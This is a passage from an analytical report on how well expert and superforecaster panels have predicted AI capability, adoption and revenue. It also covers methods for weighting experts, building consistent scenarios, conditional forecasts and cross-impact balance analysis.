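They instead set the weights on 80% of each study's test questions, tested them on the remaining 20%, and repeated this for every possible split. Performance weights had the better average score in 26 of 33 studies. If the two methods were equally good, a result at least that lopsided would happen about once in a thousand times. Cooke and colleagues later extended the comparison to 49 studies, and performance weights did better in 42.

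Performance weighting had the advantage because it gave narrower ranges. On the held-out questions, its average calibration score was 0.43, compared with 0.54 for equal weighting, so the equally weighted pool was slightly better calibrated. In the 33 studies, the information score was about twice as high with performance weights, and a doubling roughly halves the width of a 90% range. The overall score is the calibration score multiplied by the information score, and the weights are calculated the same way. A planner who mainly fears that the true value will fall outside the range could reasonably prefer the equally weighted pool.

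These results are good evidence that experts who do well on some test questions tend to do well on others from the same set. They are weaker evidence of how well those experts will do on the questions that matter, whose answers are rarely known in time to check the estimates.

### Test questions for AI adoption

According to Hanea and Nane, the best test questions concern the same subject as the main question and have answers that appear soon after the elicitation. In their example, a panel asked in November 2019 about the percentage of unvaccinated children in Europe in 2030 could be tested on figures from a World Health Organization report due that December.

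The St. Louis survey could supply similar questions for assisted work hours. Experts could forecast the next quarterly share, or the share in business and financial occupations. They could also forecast the share of users who spend at least an hour per workday with generative AI, which was 31.9% in data the St. Louis Fed published in 2025. Equitable Growth reports the share of occupations in which at least half of workers use AI, which was 40% in September 2026. The experts may have seen that figure, so the organizer should ask about the next edition.

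Cooke originally recommended eight to ten test questions. Hanea and Nane prefer at least 15 for a workshop of a day or more. For AI adoption, the organizer should take the questions from several sources, because the calibration score assumes that the answers are independent. If all 15 come from one quarter of one survey, an unexpected jump in AI use could push most of the answers above the experts' ranges. An expert would then look badly calibrated because of a single mistake.

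The time horizon is harder to match, because experts who predict next quarter's figure well may not do as well for 2030. Organizers could add questions about how far older technologies, such as office computers, had spread four or five years after an early survey. These questions would cover the right length of time but a different technology, and Hanea and Nane regard questions about past events in a related subject as a last resort.

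The AI panel's own forecasts for 2025 and 2027 are on the right subject and cover longer periods. Panelists gave 25%, 50% and 75% quantiles, so 25% of outcomes should fall in each of the four intervals, and the calibration formula needs no further changes. Forecasts of one quantity at two dates are far too few to rank panelists, but the panel answers several questions a month. Until the outcomes of enough of those questions are known, an analyst has little basis for weighting panelists unequally in the 2030 forecast.

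## Which assumptions panels have got right so far

Nearly all the numerical AI forecasts whose dates have passed were for the end of 2025, and they come from two groups. One is the expert panel that forecast AI-assisted work hours. The other is the 421 people who answered the AI Digest's survey, most of whom found it through X or the site's newsletter. These respondents were mostly early in their AI careers, and half expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. Epoch AI compared the survey answers with the outcomes. The outcome for the panel's work-hours forecast comes from Todd (2026), *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Benjamin Todd writes about AI and sits on the panel, so he was also assessing his own forecast.

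| Kind | Panel and time of forecast | Quantity at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome | Error | Outcome ÷ forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | AI Digest, winter 2024–25 | RE-Bench, machine learning problems (human experts = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 | +0.03 | 1.03 |
| Capability | AI Digest, winter 2024–25 | SWE-bench Verified, software problems | 88% | 80.9% | −7.1 points | 0.92 |
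| Capability | AI Digest, winter 2024–25 | Cybench, cybersecurity competition tasks | 62% | 82% | +20 points | 1.32 |
| Capability | AI Digest, winter 2024–25 | OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 60% | 72.6% | +12.6 points | 1.21 |
| Capability | AI Digest, winter 2024–25 | FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% | +0.7 points | 1.02 |
| Capability | Expert panel, summer 2025 | FrontierMath | 31% | 40.7% | +9.7 points | 1.31 |
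| Adoption | Expert panel, autumn 2025 | US work hours assisted by generative AI | 4% | 5.7% | +1.7 points | 1.43 |
| Revenue | AI Digest, winter 2024–25 | Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | +$14.4 billion | 1.90 |
| Wider impact | AI Digest, winter 2024–25 | Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.625% | −1.4 points | 0.31 |

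Five of the nine forecasts were clearly too low, two were too high, and two were almost exact. Some of the outcomes are a little uncertain. The RE-Bench result covers one model on five of the seven problems, and Epoch AI raised the OSWorld result from 66.3% to 72.6% after first publishing its comparison, which doubled the forecast's error.

The ranking of the forecasts depends on how their errors are measured. In percentage points, the Cybench forecast was the furthest off and the work-hours forecast was among the closest, but as a ratio, the work-hours forecast was further off than Cybench. The ratio matters more to a planner whose costs rise in proportion to assisted hours. At $10 million per percentage point, that planner would have budgeted $40 million and needed $57 million. For scores near 100%, comparing failure rates is more useful. The SWE-bench forecast was 9% too high, but it implied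 that AI would fail on 12% of the problems, and the actual failure rate was 19%. Someone using the forecast to estimate how much AI output people would have to fix would have been too low by a factor of 1.6.

The Cybench forecast was off because many respondents were partly forecasting what AI companies would disclose. They thought companies would avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test, since these might attract scrutiny. On SWE-bench, respondents argued that companies were optimizing their models for the test and that scores usually rise fast once they start climbing. Epoch AI considers these arguments broadly right and can't fully explain why the score stopped short of 90%.

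The AI Digest respondents also estimated whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of the risks its models pose. They gave a 60% chance of a rise for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks. All three ratings rose. The respondents' average Brier score was 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 they would have got by answering 50% each time. On the CBRN question, many doubted that AI could develop a truly new threat. But a model could also meet OpenAI's definition by giving meaningful help to people with basic training, which was an easier condition, and Epoch AI thinks a model met it. A fourth question, on persuasion, could not be scored because OpenAI dropped the category.

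### What the work-hours result shows

The 5.7% outcome was higher than at least three quarters of the experts' central estimates, most of which were between 3% and 5.1%. It was still within the typical expert's own middle range of 2.5% to 6%.

The experts overestimated how fast adoption would grow, even though their forecast was too low. They forecast 4%, double the outdated 2.0% baseline, while the share actually rose by 39%, from 4.1% in late 2024 to 5.7%. The low baseline partly offset the high growth rate. If they had started from 4.1% and still expected a doubling, they would have forecast 8.2%, which is 2.5 points too high. Adding two points would have given 6.1%, only 0.4 points too high.

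The baseline correction of 2.1 points was larger than the forecast error of 1.7 points, and the lower and upper bounds for late 2024 were 5 points apart. The result is therefore a fair measure of how well experts forecast the survey's midpoint, but it is little evidence of how well they predict the hours people actually spend using AI. A planner who multiplied the 2030 forecast of 18% by 1.43 to correct for pessimism would get 26%, but would mostly be correcting for a baseline mistake.

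### Forecasts overtaken before their date

Events have already passed several forecasts for later years, or come close.

| Panel and time of forecast | Quantity | Median forecast | Latest result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert panel, summer 2025 | FrontierMath, end of 2027 | 55% | 94% in September 2026 |
| Expert panel, summer 2025 | FrontierMath, end of 2030 | 75% | 94% in September 2026 |
| Expert panel, late 2025 | LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), 2026 | 14% | 33% or more by around the end of 2025 |
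| Expert panel, late 2025 | LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), end of 2030 | 33% | 33% or more by around the end of 2025 |
| Expert panel, spring 2026 | Longest software task with 80% success, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours in May 2026 |
| Superforecasters | Annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion | $100 billion in July 2026 |

A list like this makes forecasters look more pessimistic than they were. The best score ever achieved can't fall, so a forecast for 2030 can turn out too low in 2026, but nobody can know it was too high until 2030. Suppose a panel makes ten such forecasts, five that will prove too low and five too high. A reviewer who checks after a year might find two of the low ones and none of the high ones, and report that every known error was an underestimate.

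The FrontierMath miss is too large to explain this way. The median expert thought the 2030 score had only a one-in-four chance of exceeding 93%, and AI exceeded 93% more than four years early.

LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) is a set of difficult programming problems. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed on December 20, 2025, which matched the median forecast for 2030. Todd gives 53% for the end of the year. A reader of the Institute's post pointed out that the test had only 15 problems. When the panelists answered, each of the four leading models had solved one. The forecast of 14% therefore amounts to about two problems, and GPT-5.2 solved five. On such a short test, a model that should solve a third of the problems on average will often score 12 percentage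 points higher or lower by luck. The panel's forecast was too low, but by less than "five years early" suggests.

The revenue forecasts were wrong even though revenue is easier to measure than skill. *AI 2027*, a scenario of unusually fast AI takeoff, has the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, but Anthropic was earning around $65 billion by then. In other respects events have moved more slowly than in the scenario, and Todd puts the overall pace at 70–90% of the scenario's. Revenue forecasts can also be too high, as Todd now thinks may be true of his own forecast that the leading companies would reach $225 billion by the end of 2026.

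### A Millennium Prize Problem

In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute in the US offered $1 million for the solution of each of seven famous problems. The expert panel's median forecasts were a 10% chance that AI would solve or substantially assist in solving one by the end of 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced that 10,000 AI agents had solved one, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. The agents proved that the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down in three dimensions. Anyone can check the proof with the computer program Lean.

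If the proof counts, the forecasts for later dates scored better, with a Brier penalty of 0.16 for 2040, 0.64 for 2030 and 0.81 for 2027. The median expert thought a solution more likely than not but expected it much later. Researchers who answered AI Impacts' survey in December 2024 expected an even longer wait, with a median date of about 2054 for AI solving an open problem of this kind, as Todd reports.

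The panel's short-term figures are close to what one would get by ignoring AI. Mathematicians had solved one of the seven problems in 25 years. At that rate, the chance of another solution was about 9% by the end of 2027, 19% by 2030 and 46% by 2040. Some panelists argued from this history. Others relied on a January 2025 statement by the head of Google DeepMind that his company was close to solving one of the problems, later identified as Navier-Stokes. They had the right problem but the wrong company. Skeptics had dismissed such statements because the people making them had a stake in the matter, which was generally reasonable but misleading here.

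People could still dispute how to score the 2027 forecast. Murphy and colleagues report that several panelists gave low probabilities because the prize rules require at least two years between publication and award. A proof from September 2026 can't win before September 2028. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*, OpenAI says it will not claim the prize, and it is up to the Clay Institute and mathematicians to decide whether the result meets the criteria. A panelist who answered 3% because of the rules may have been estimating the chance of an award, while one who answered 20% was estimating the chance of a proof.

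The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster has asked whether OpenAI drew on his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge. OpenAI denies that it did. The answer affects who deserves credit but hardly affects the forecast, because the forecasting question also covers problems that AI substantially helps to solve.

### Earlier contests and the 2022 tournament

Forecasters underestimated AI benchmark scores before either of these panels existed. In 2021, the machine learning professor Jacob Steinhardt began running contests to predict progress on tests such as MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that the results fell far into the upper tail of the forecasters' distributions. It says that superforecasters were furthest off, and that machine learning researchers had improved by the second year while superforecasters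 had not. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) says instead that experts underestimated progress even more than the contest's forecasters did. The two accounts may refer to different years or groups, but both report that the predictions were too low.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 provides a broader test, since it also covered subjects other than AI. By September 2025, 38 of its 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that participants had assigned to what actually happened on four AI questions:

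| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The four outcomes were far from independent, because better language models would raise all four results together. Treating them as independent would therefore understate the chance of all four happening, putting it at about 1 in 500 by the experts' figures and 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters'. Someone who misjudged progress in language models would get all four forecasts wrong, but could have got them all right by luck if progress had been slow.

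The same caution applies to the forecasts for 2025 and later, where the misses provide fewer independent tests of the panels than the number of rows suggests. FrontierMath, LiveCodeBench Pro and the length of software tasks all depend on the same models, and AI revenue depends partly on how good those models are. Forecasters may also have made the same mistakes. Todd says he missed partly because AI progress sped up in 2024 and he often placed his forecasts halfway between the old pace and the new one, but the new pace continued. He says he also underrated how much benchmark scores can jump, since at a steady pace a score may double from 10% to 20% as quickly as it did from 2% to 4%. Either mistake, if others shared it, would lower many forecasts at once. A slowdown could similarly make many of the next forecasts too high.

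The tournament's participants were too optimistic about climate technology, so they evidently did not underestimate technology in general. Experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Experts expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million. These carbon removal forecasts were 60 and 32 times too high, a far larger ratio than any of the AI misses for 2025, though the error is tiny compared with global emissions.

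### What explains the pattern?

The length of the forecast explains little of this record, although longer forecasts are harder. The AI Digest respondents were almost exactly right about FrontierMath a year ahead, while the expert panel was about ten points too low forecasting half as far ahead. This may be partly because many AI Digest respondents saw OpenAI's own score of 24% as the starting point, while the experts saw Epoch AI's independently measured 19%. Even very short forecasts went wrong. On LiveCodeBench Pro, the result forecast for 2030 arrived within weeks.

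General optimism about AI doesn't explain it either. AI Digest respondents who expected machines to outperform people at everything by 2030 gave higher benchmark forecasts than the rest, but they were no more accurate.

The speed of change seems more important. Forecasters expected moderately fast growth in quantities that turned out to grow at very different rates.

| Quantity | Growth forecast for 2025 | Actual growth |
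|---|---|---|
| Americans who name technology as the top problem | about 5-fold | about 1.5-fold |
| AI-assisted work hours | 2-fold | 1.4-fold |
| AI company revenue | 3.4-fold | 4.8-fold |

The climate questions also fit this pattern, since participants expected a lot of change where little occurred. But sorting forecasts by outcome would produce some of this pattern even if forecasters were unbiased, because a quantity that grows surprisingly fast is by definition one that people expected to grow more slowly. Planners can use the comparison only if they can tell in advance which quantities are likely to move fast, and the obvious guide is growth over the previous year or two.

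Epoch AI suggests that respondents did worse on real-world impacts because they had less good data to extrapolate from. That explanation is plausible for public concern, where respondents mostly seem to have picked a round number like 1% or 2%. It is less convincing for revenue, which had a clear recent history and still produced one of the largest errors. Forecasts based on good data can also miss when the trend speeds up.

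There is little evidence that panels forecast capability better than adoption, or the reverse. Only one forecast of AI use at work has reached its target date, and revenue is an imperfect substitute. Over roughly the same year, revenue grew 4.8-fold while assisted work hours grew 1.4-fold. Companies can earn much more from software developers who run AI agents all day without many more people using AI in their jobs. A planner who used revenue growth to update an estimate of assisted hours would have got a figure more than three times too high.

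Most forecasters did not expect AI to have large effects on GDP or employment by now, and Todd sees none so far. This counts in their favor, but it was the easiest forecast to make. Forecasters could make it without being able to predict when large effects will come, which a labor department needs to know to plan training.

### Do forecasters learn from their misses?

Forecasters have slightly raised their expectations of AI's impact. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, the expert panel rated how important AI would be by 2040 on a scale where credit cards are level 7, electricity is 8 and agriculture is 9. Among people who answered both times, the average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute.

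The superforecasters now expect some milestones sooner than the experts do. In the second survey, their median date for AI that completes eight-hour software tasks with 80% success was 2028, compared with 2030 for the experts. In the earlier contests, superforecasters were usually more cautious than experts. It is too early to say whether the change makes them more accurate.

### Do panels beat a trend line?

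A panel's forecasts should at least be more accurate than assuming no change. Of the nine forecasts for 2025, those for the benchmarks and revenue clearly were. For public concern, the forecast was 2% and the actual figure was 0.625%, so assuming no change would have been much closer, at about 0.4%. On work hours, the experts did better than they would have by repeating the 2.0% they had seen, and about as well as they would have by repeating the corrected figure of 4.1%.

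Extending the recent trend is harder to beat than assuming no change. In the 2022 tournament, individual experts and superforecasters failed to beat either rule. Taking the median of all participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which the Forecasting Research Institute considers weak evidence of an advantage over assuming no change, but not over extending the trend. Both rules could do well fairly easily, because many of the questions concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. But the finding agrees with an older long-term study, cited in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, in which experts predicted political outcomes less accurately than crude extrapolation did.

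The difficulty with AI benchmarks is deciding which trend to extend. On FrontierMath, the best score rose from 1% in June 2024 to 19% in April 2025, just before the expert panel answered. A straight line through those two scores adds about 1.8 percentage points a month. An analyst could instead assume that the odds of solving a problem grow by a constant percentage each month. This produces an S-shaped curve that rises steeply in the middle and levels off near 100%.

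| Method | End of 2025 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 34% | 50% |
| S-shaped curve | 77% | 98% |
| Expert panel | 31% | about 40% (between its forecasts for 2025 and 2027) |
| Actual best score | 41% | 94% |

The straight line was closer at first, and the S-shaped curve was closer nine months later. Choosing either would have been hard to defend in advance. The panelists had considered both shapes. One expected gains to accelerate as scores approached 50%, while many of those with low forecasts thought the fastest progress was already over. Still, the straight line required no expertise and was closer than the panel's median forecast on both dates.

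The forecast for software tasks was also cautious compared with the trend. In the panel's first survey, one panelist put growth in the length of tasks AI can complete at 4-fold to 10-fold a year. At that rate, the 1.5 hours that panelists saw in April 2026 would grow to about 4 to 7.5 hours by the end of the year, but the experts' median forecast was 3.4 hours. However, extrapolation also did poorly on revenue, where even tripling the true starting figure would have fallen well short.

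So far, panels have not shown that their central estimates are better than a sensible trend line. A planner can calculate the line in a few minutes and ask panelists why they depart from it. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports no significant difference between teams of AI and professional forecasters, so an AI system can supply a cheap third estimate.

### Open forecasts to watch

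The next test of the work-hours forecasts will come at the end of 2027, for which the experts' median was 8%. The measured share was 6.3% in the second quarter of 2026. By the end of 2027 it will reach about 8.5% if it keeps rising by the same number of percentage points a year, or about 9.7% if it keeps growing at the same percentage rate. The experts' forecast is slightly below both figures but could easily still prove right.

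The panel's forecasts for investment were again below the trend. The median expert expected global private investment in AI to rise from $130 billion in 2024 to $200 billion in 2027 and $260 billion in 2030. One panelist calculated that linear growth would bring it to $242 billion in 2027 and $355 billion in 2030, and exponential growth to $360 billion and $997 billion. Some of the panelists with lower forecasts expected an investment bubble to burst, which extending a trend line can't predict. If it does burst, the panel's forecast may be more accurate than the trend for the first time on a major AI quantity.

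The panel expected driverless taxis to spread faster at first than the trend implied, but to reach a similar share of trips by 2030. The median expert forecast that autonomous vehicles would provide 7% of US ride-hailing trips in 2027 and 20% in 2030. When the experts answered, the estimated share was 0.27%, based on 250,000 weekly rides by Waymo, Google's sister company, in April 2025. A professional superforecaster who assumed that the share would roughly double every year forecast 2.2% in 2027 and 17.3% in 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*.

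No official source publishes the share, but weekly ride counts give a rough check. If total US ride-hailing trips stay constant, autonomous rides must grow about 2.1-fold a year to meet the 2030 forecast, reaching roughly 900,000 a week at the end of 2026. To meet the 2027 forecast, they must grow 3.4-fold a year, reaching about 2 million a week by the same date. A planner who finds a count near 900,000 then can keep 20% as an assumption for 2030 but lower the one for 2027.

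## Building a consistent scenario from panel estimates

A planner who needs several assumptions can't safely combine the median forecasts for each. Adoption, employment and productivity depend on one another, and the medians may come from panelists who expect very different futures. For example, if three panelists forecast how much office work AI will assist in 2030 and how the number of office jobs will have changed by then, the two medians may come from different panelists.

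| | Office hours assisted | Change in office jobs | What the panelist has in mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panelist A | 6% | +5% | AI disappoints, and offices carry on much as before |
| Panelist B | 30% | +3% | AI helps people with a large part of their work |
| Panelist C | 12% | −20% | AI takes over whole tasks, and people do the rest mostly unaided |
| Median | 12% | +3% | |

The medians describe offices where AI is a minor tool and employment grows slightly. Yet B and C, two of the three panelists, expect AI to transform office work. The 12% comes from C, who thinks many tasks will no longer involve people, and the +3% comes from B, who thinks people will keep those tasks. A planner who used the medians would not fund the large training program required in B's scenario or the effort to find new work for a fifth of office staff required in C's.

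The means, 16% and −4%, don't match anyone's expectations either, but they do preserve totals. If each panelist's probabilities for three scenarios add up to 100%, so do the means, but the medians may not. This is why Murphy and colleagues reported means for their scenario questions and medians for most others.

The simplest remedy is to build each scenario from one panelist's full set of answers. With a hundred panelists, the analyst can group similar sets and take a typical one from each group. This shows which outcomes panelists expect together, but the organizer has to ask them how their forecasts would change if AI progressed faster or slower.

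### Forecasts for different speeds of AI progress

A conditional forecast assumes that something else happens. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) used such forecasts to separate beliefs about AI from beliefs about the economy. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they invited 4,866 economists, AI company staff and AI policy researchers. Of these, 147 (3%) completed the survey, which took eight hours on average and paid experts $100 an hour. The final sample had 69 economists, 52 AI specialists, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public.

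Participants read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, much like those in the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. In the moderate scenario, for example, AI can do almost all freelance software jobs that take an experienced person five days, and driverless taxis can go anywhere a human driver can. Participants gave each scenario a probability, forecast the economy without assuming any one scenario, and then forecast it again assuming each scenario in turn.

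On average, the economists gave 39% to slow progress, 47% to moderate and 14% to rapid. As in the earlier panel, they were predicting which scenario a group of experts would choose, so the 14% is not strictly a probability of rapid progress.

The table shows each group's median forecast, first with everything taken into account and then assuming rapid progress. Growth is the average yearly rate over about five years up to the date. Participation is the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, which was 62% in February 2026.

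| | Growth, 2030 | Growth, 2050 | Participation, 2030 | Participation, 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% / 3.3% | 2.5% / 3.5% | 61% / 59% | 58% / 55% |
| AI specialists | 2.5% / 3.7% | 3.0% / 5.3% | 61% / 60% | 60% / 54% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% / 3.7% | 2.5% / 4.0% | 62% / 59% | 58% / 55% |
| Public | 2.4% / 3.5% | 2.8% / 4.5% | 62% / 61% | 60% / 58% |

The economists expected growth somewhat below the 4.06% average of 1951 to 1973, even with machines that surpass people at most mental and physical tasks. Their most common explanation was that new technology spreads slowly, as electricity, cars and personal computers did. Karger and colleagues also mention that the survey displayed historical data prominently, which may have anchored the forecasts.

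To estimate how many jobs AI would eliminate under rapid progress, the researchers compared the economists' forecasts of participation in 2050 under slow progress (59.2%) and rapid progress (55.0%). Applied to about 270 million adults, the difference of 4.2 percentage points is about 11 million people, which they rounded to 10 million. They caution that AI may not account for the whole gap, because a world with rapid AI progress probably differs in other ways too. For instance, it might have had more investment and fewer trade wars. These differences matter when estimating how many jobs a slowdown in AI would save, though not when simply describing a world with rapid progress.

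Medians for the same scenario can also be inconsistent. Under rapid progress, the economists' medians for 2030 were 3.3% yearly growth in output and 3.2% in labor productivity, which implies that hours worked grow by only about 0.1% a year. But participation falls from 62.6% at the start of 2025 to about 59%. To make up for that, the adult population would have to grow by more than 1% a year, or people would have to work longer hours. This doesn't prove that anyone made a mistake, because the measures may not cover exactly the same parts of the economy. But a scenario writer should take two of the three figures from the panel and calculate the third.

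Combining surveys creates further problems of this kind. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* includes a forecast that life expectancy would rise by ten years under rapid progress. The labor force participation rate counts retired people as outside the labor force, so longer lives could lower it even if nobody lost a job to AI. A writer who uses forecasts of both life expectancy and participation has to decide when people retire.

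### A second estimate of assisted work hours

The economists' median forecast for the share of US work hours assisted by generative AI in 2030 was 10.1%. It was 8.0% assuming slow progress, 12.9% assuming moderate progress and 24.2% assuming rapid progress. The 10.1% is well below the earlier panel's 18%, even though the study by Karger and colleagues gives a higher current value (3.35% instead of 2.0%). The economists therefore expected the share to triple, while the earlier panel expected it to grow ninefold.

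If everyone had multiplied the baseline by the same factor, the higher baseline would have produced the higher forecast. The comparison is weak evidence against that explanation of the 18%, because the two groups were different people answering at different times. It is stronger evidence that a planner shouldn't rely too heavily on either number.

A forecaster's conditional and overall forecasts should fit together. The expected value overall must equal the expected values in the scenarios, weighted by their probabilities. The economists' medians for growth in 2030 roughly pass this test:

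0.386 × 2.0 + 0.474 × 2.6 + 0.140 × 3.3 ≈ 2.5

For work hours, the same calculation gives 12.6%, not 10.1%. The rule applies to one person's expected values, not to medians across a group, so every economist could still have been consistent. Karger and colleagues checked individual answers and invited people whose forecasts conflicted to revise them. A planner who needs an overall figure that matches the three scenarios should calculate it person by person.

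### Do economists disagree about AI or about the economy?

Almost all the disagreement among the economists concerned AI's effects. Karger and colleagues split the variance of the pooled forecasts into four parts:

| Source of variance | Growth, 2030 | Participation, 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Each economist's uncertainty about the outcome in a given scenario | 78.7% | 56.7% |
| Disagreement about the outcome in a given scenario | 16.1% | 39.7% |
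| Each economist's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% | 3.5% |
| Disagreement about which scenario will happen | 0.3% | 0.2% |

Disagreement about AI progress accounts for only about 2% of the disagreement about growth (0.3 out of 16.4). This contradicts an argument by Cunningham (2025), whom the study quotes, that people who disagree about AI's economic future disagree mostly about the AI itself.

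The result depends heavily on how little the economists expect rapid progress to change. For this analysis, the researchers merged the slow and moderate scenarios. If rapid progress has a probability p and adds d percentage points to growth, uncertainty about whether it will happen adds a variance of p(1 − p)d². The economists' medians put d at about 1:

0.14 × 0.86 × 1² ≈ 0.12

That is about 5% of the total variance of 2.2. With a d of 10, it would be about 12, far more than the rest of the variance combined. So even if Cunningham is wrong about these economists, he may be right about a debate that includes people who expect AI to cause explosive growth.

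Some of the apparent disagreement about effects could also come from different assumptions about AI, since two people who assume "rapid progress" may imagine different AI systems. Karger and colleagues think this matters little. Participants who departed from the descriptions mostly did so in the same way, assuming faster progress in mental tasks and slower progress in robotics.

A planner needs more than one scenario for each speed of AI progress. Under rapid progress, the middle 80% of the economists' pooled distribution for labor force participation in 2050 runs from about 45% to 65%. The lower end would mean tens of millions of people leaving the workforce, while the upper end is above today's rate. The rapid-progress scenario therefore needs at least two versions, one with many lost jobs and one with few.

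### Why conditional forecasts are hard to check

Most conditional forecasts are never scored. If the 14% probability of rapid progress is about right, there is an 86% chance that nobody will be able to compare the economists' forecasts for that scenario with a real outcome. Forecasters who know this have less reason to make an effort, because an error that would add 10 penalty points if the scenario happened adds only 1.4 on average. Even if rapid progress happens, it will provide only one test of the forecasts.

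Forecasts about policies have the same problem. Karger and colleagues asked what would happen if the US introduced a retraining program that offered displaced workers up to $25,000 a year for up to two years. The economists' median forecast was that the program would raise labor-force participation in 2030 by half a percentage point. But they thought it unlikely that the government would introduce any of the study's six policies by the end of 2026.

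Adopting a retraining program wouldn't show whether it works either. Governments are most likely to pay for retraining when many people are losing their jobs, so labor force participation could fall even if the program helped.

Consistency checks can catch some mistakes, but a consistent forecaster can still be wrong. Organizers can also ask conditional questions about the next year or two, where more of the conditions will come true, and see which forecasters are accurate.

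### Checking combinations with cross-impact balance

Ten factors with three possible states each produce 59,049 combinations, far too many to ask a panel about. In cross-impact balance analysis, experts instead judge how each state of one factor affects each state of another, usually on a scale from −3 (strongly hinders) to +3 (strongly promotes). The analysis then uses these scores to calculate which combinations are internally consistent. *Properties of Cross-Impact Balance Analysis* (Weimer-Jehle, 2009) describes the method, which dates from 2001.

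In this invented example, the rows are causes and the columns are effects:

| | Light AI use | Heavy AI use | Office jobs grow | Office jobs shrink | Strict rules | Loose rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light AI use | | | +2 | −2 | +1 | −1 |
| Heavy AI use | | | −2 | +2 | −2 | +2 |
| Office jobs grow | −1 | +1 | | | 0 | 0 |
| Office jobs shrink | +1 | −1 | | | +1 | −1 |
| Strict rules | +2 | −2 | +1 | −1 | | |
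| Loose rules | −2 | +2 | −1 | +1 | | |

To test the combination of heavy use, growing jobs and loose rules, the analyst adds up those three rows:

- AI use: light −3, heavy +3
- Office jobs: grow −3, shrink +3
- Rules: strict −2, loose +2

A combination is consistent if every state in it scores at least as high as its alternatives. Heavy use and loose rules pass, but growing jobs fails because the other two states push towards shrinking jobs. If the analyst switches to shrinking jobs and adds up the rows again, all three states pass. Only two of the eight possible combinations are consistent: heavy use with shrinking jobs and loose rules, and light use with growing jobs and strict rules. In Weimer-Jehle's own example, about five people who influence each other's opinions, 2 of 243 combinations are consistent.

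Panelist B expects heavy use and growing jobs, a combination the matrix rules out. B would reply that heavy use makes office workers more valuable, and would score its effect on growing jobs at +2 instead of −2. With that change, the combination of heavy use, growing jobs and loose rules becomes consistent.

If half the panel sides with B and the other half with the original scores, the average is 0, and the small effect of the rules is then enough to turn the outcome against B. Averaging can therefore exclude a future that half the panel expects. Running the analysis separately for each camp avoids this.

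The method also doesn't say how likely a consistent combination is or what "heavy" means in percent. The planner still needs forecasts for that.

### A simulated panel for Germany's energy transition

The number of scores grows quickly as factors are added, so *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance* (Ross and Ross, 2026) uses a language model to supply them. Google's Gemini 3 Flash played five experts in fields such as policy, infrastructure and society, who discussed Germany's energy transition up to 2050. The simulated experts agreed on 15 factors with three states each, which allow about 14 million combinations and require 1,890 scores. They also rated their confidence in each score.

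A computer then ran 10,000 simulations of the period from 2025 to 2050 in five-year steps. It varied the scores at random, by larger amounts where confidence was lower, and added shocks to see which futures survived. Next, Gemini played ten stakeholders, such as industry and households, who compared four of the resulting pathways and chose one. Finally, it played three modeling specialists, who translated that pathway into numbers such as carbon prices.

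In the chosen pathway, climate policy stays at medium strictness until 2040 and becomes strict in 2045, when the carbon price jumps. The timing of that change came from a random draw in that simulation run, but an energy modeler who copied the carbon price could easily mistake the timing for a judgment about German politics. Ross and Ross keep the full transcripts, more than 250,000 words, so a careful user can trace such details.

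The instructions also told the simulated stakeholders to prefer pathways that reach net-zero emissions by 2050, so their choice is weak evidence of which future is likely. The simulation's percentages are weak evidence too. If 60% of runs end in net zero, that figure describes how the model's scores behave under random changes, and one language model produced all the scores. Ross and Ross warn that a pathway can pass the consistency test and still make a poor story. The study includes no human panel for comparison.

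### The UK government's scenarios

The UK government used human judgment to choose among combinations of outcomes and attached no probabilities to the resulting scenarios. Its 2023 scenarios for AI in 2030 started from five critical uncertainties, meaning important factors with widely differing possible outcomes. According to the Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), taking two extreme outcomes for each gave 32 combinations. The team tested every outcome against every other and removed implausible combinations, which left 13. Experts then voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. More than 70 experts contributed to the process.

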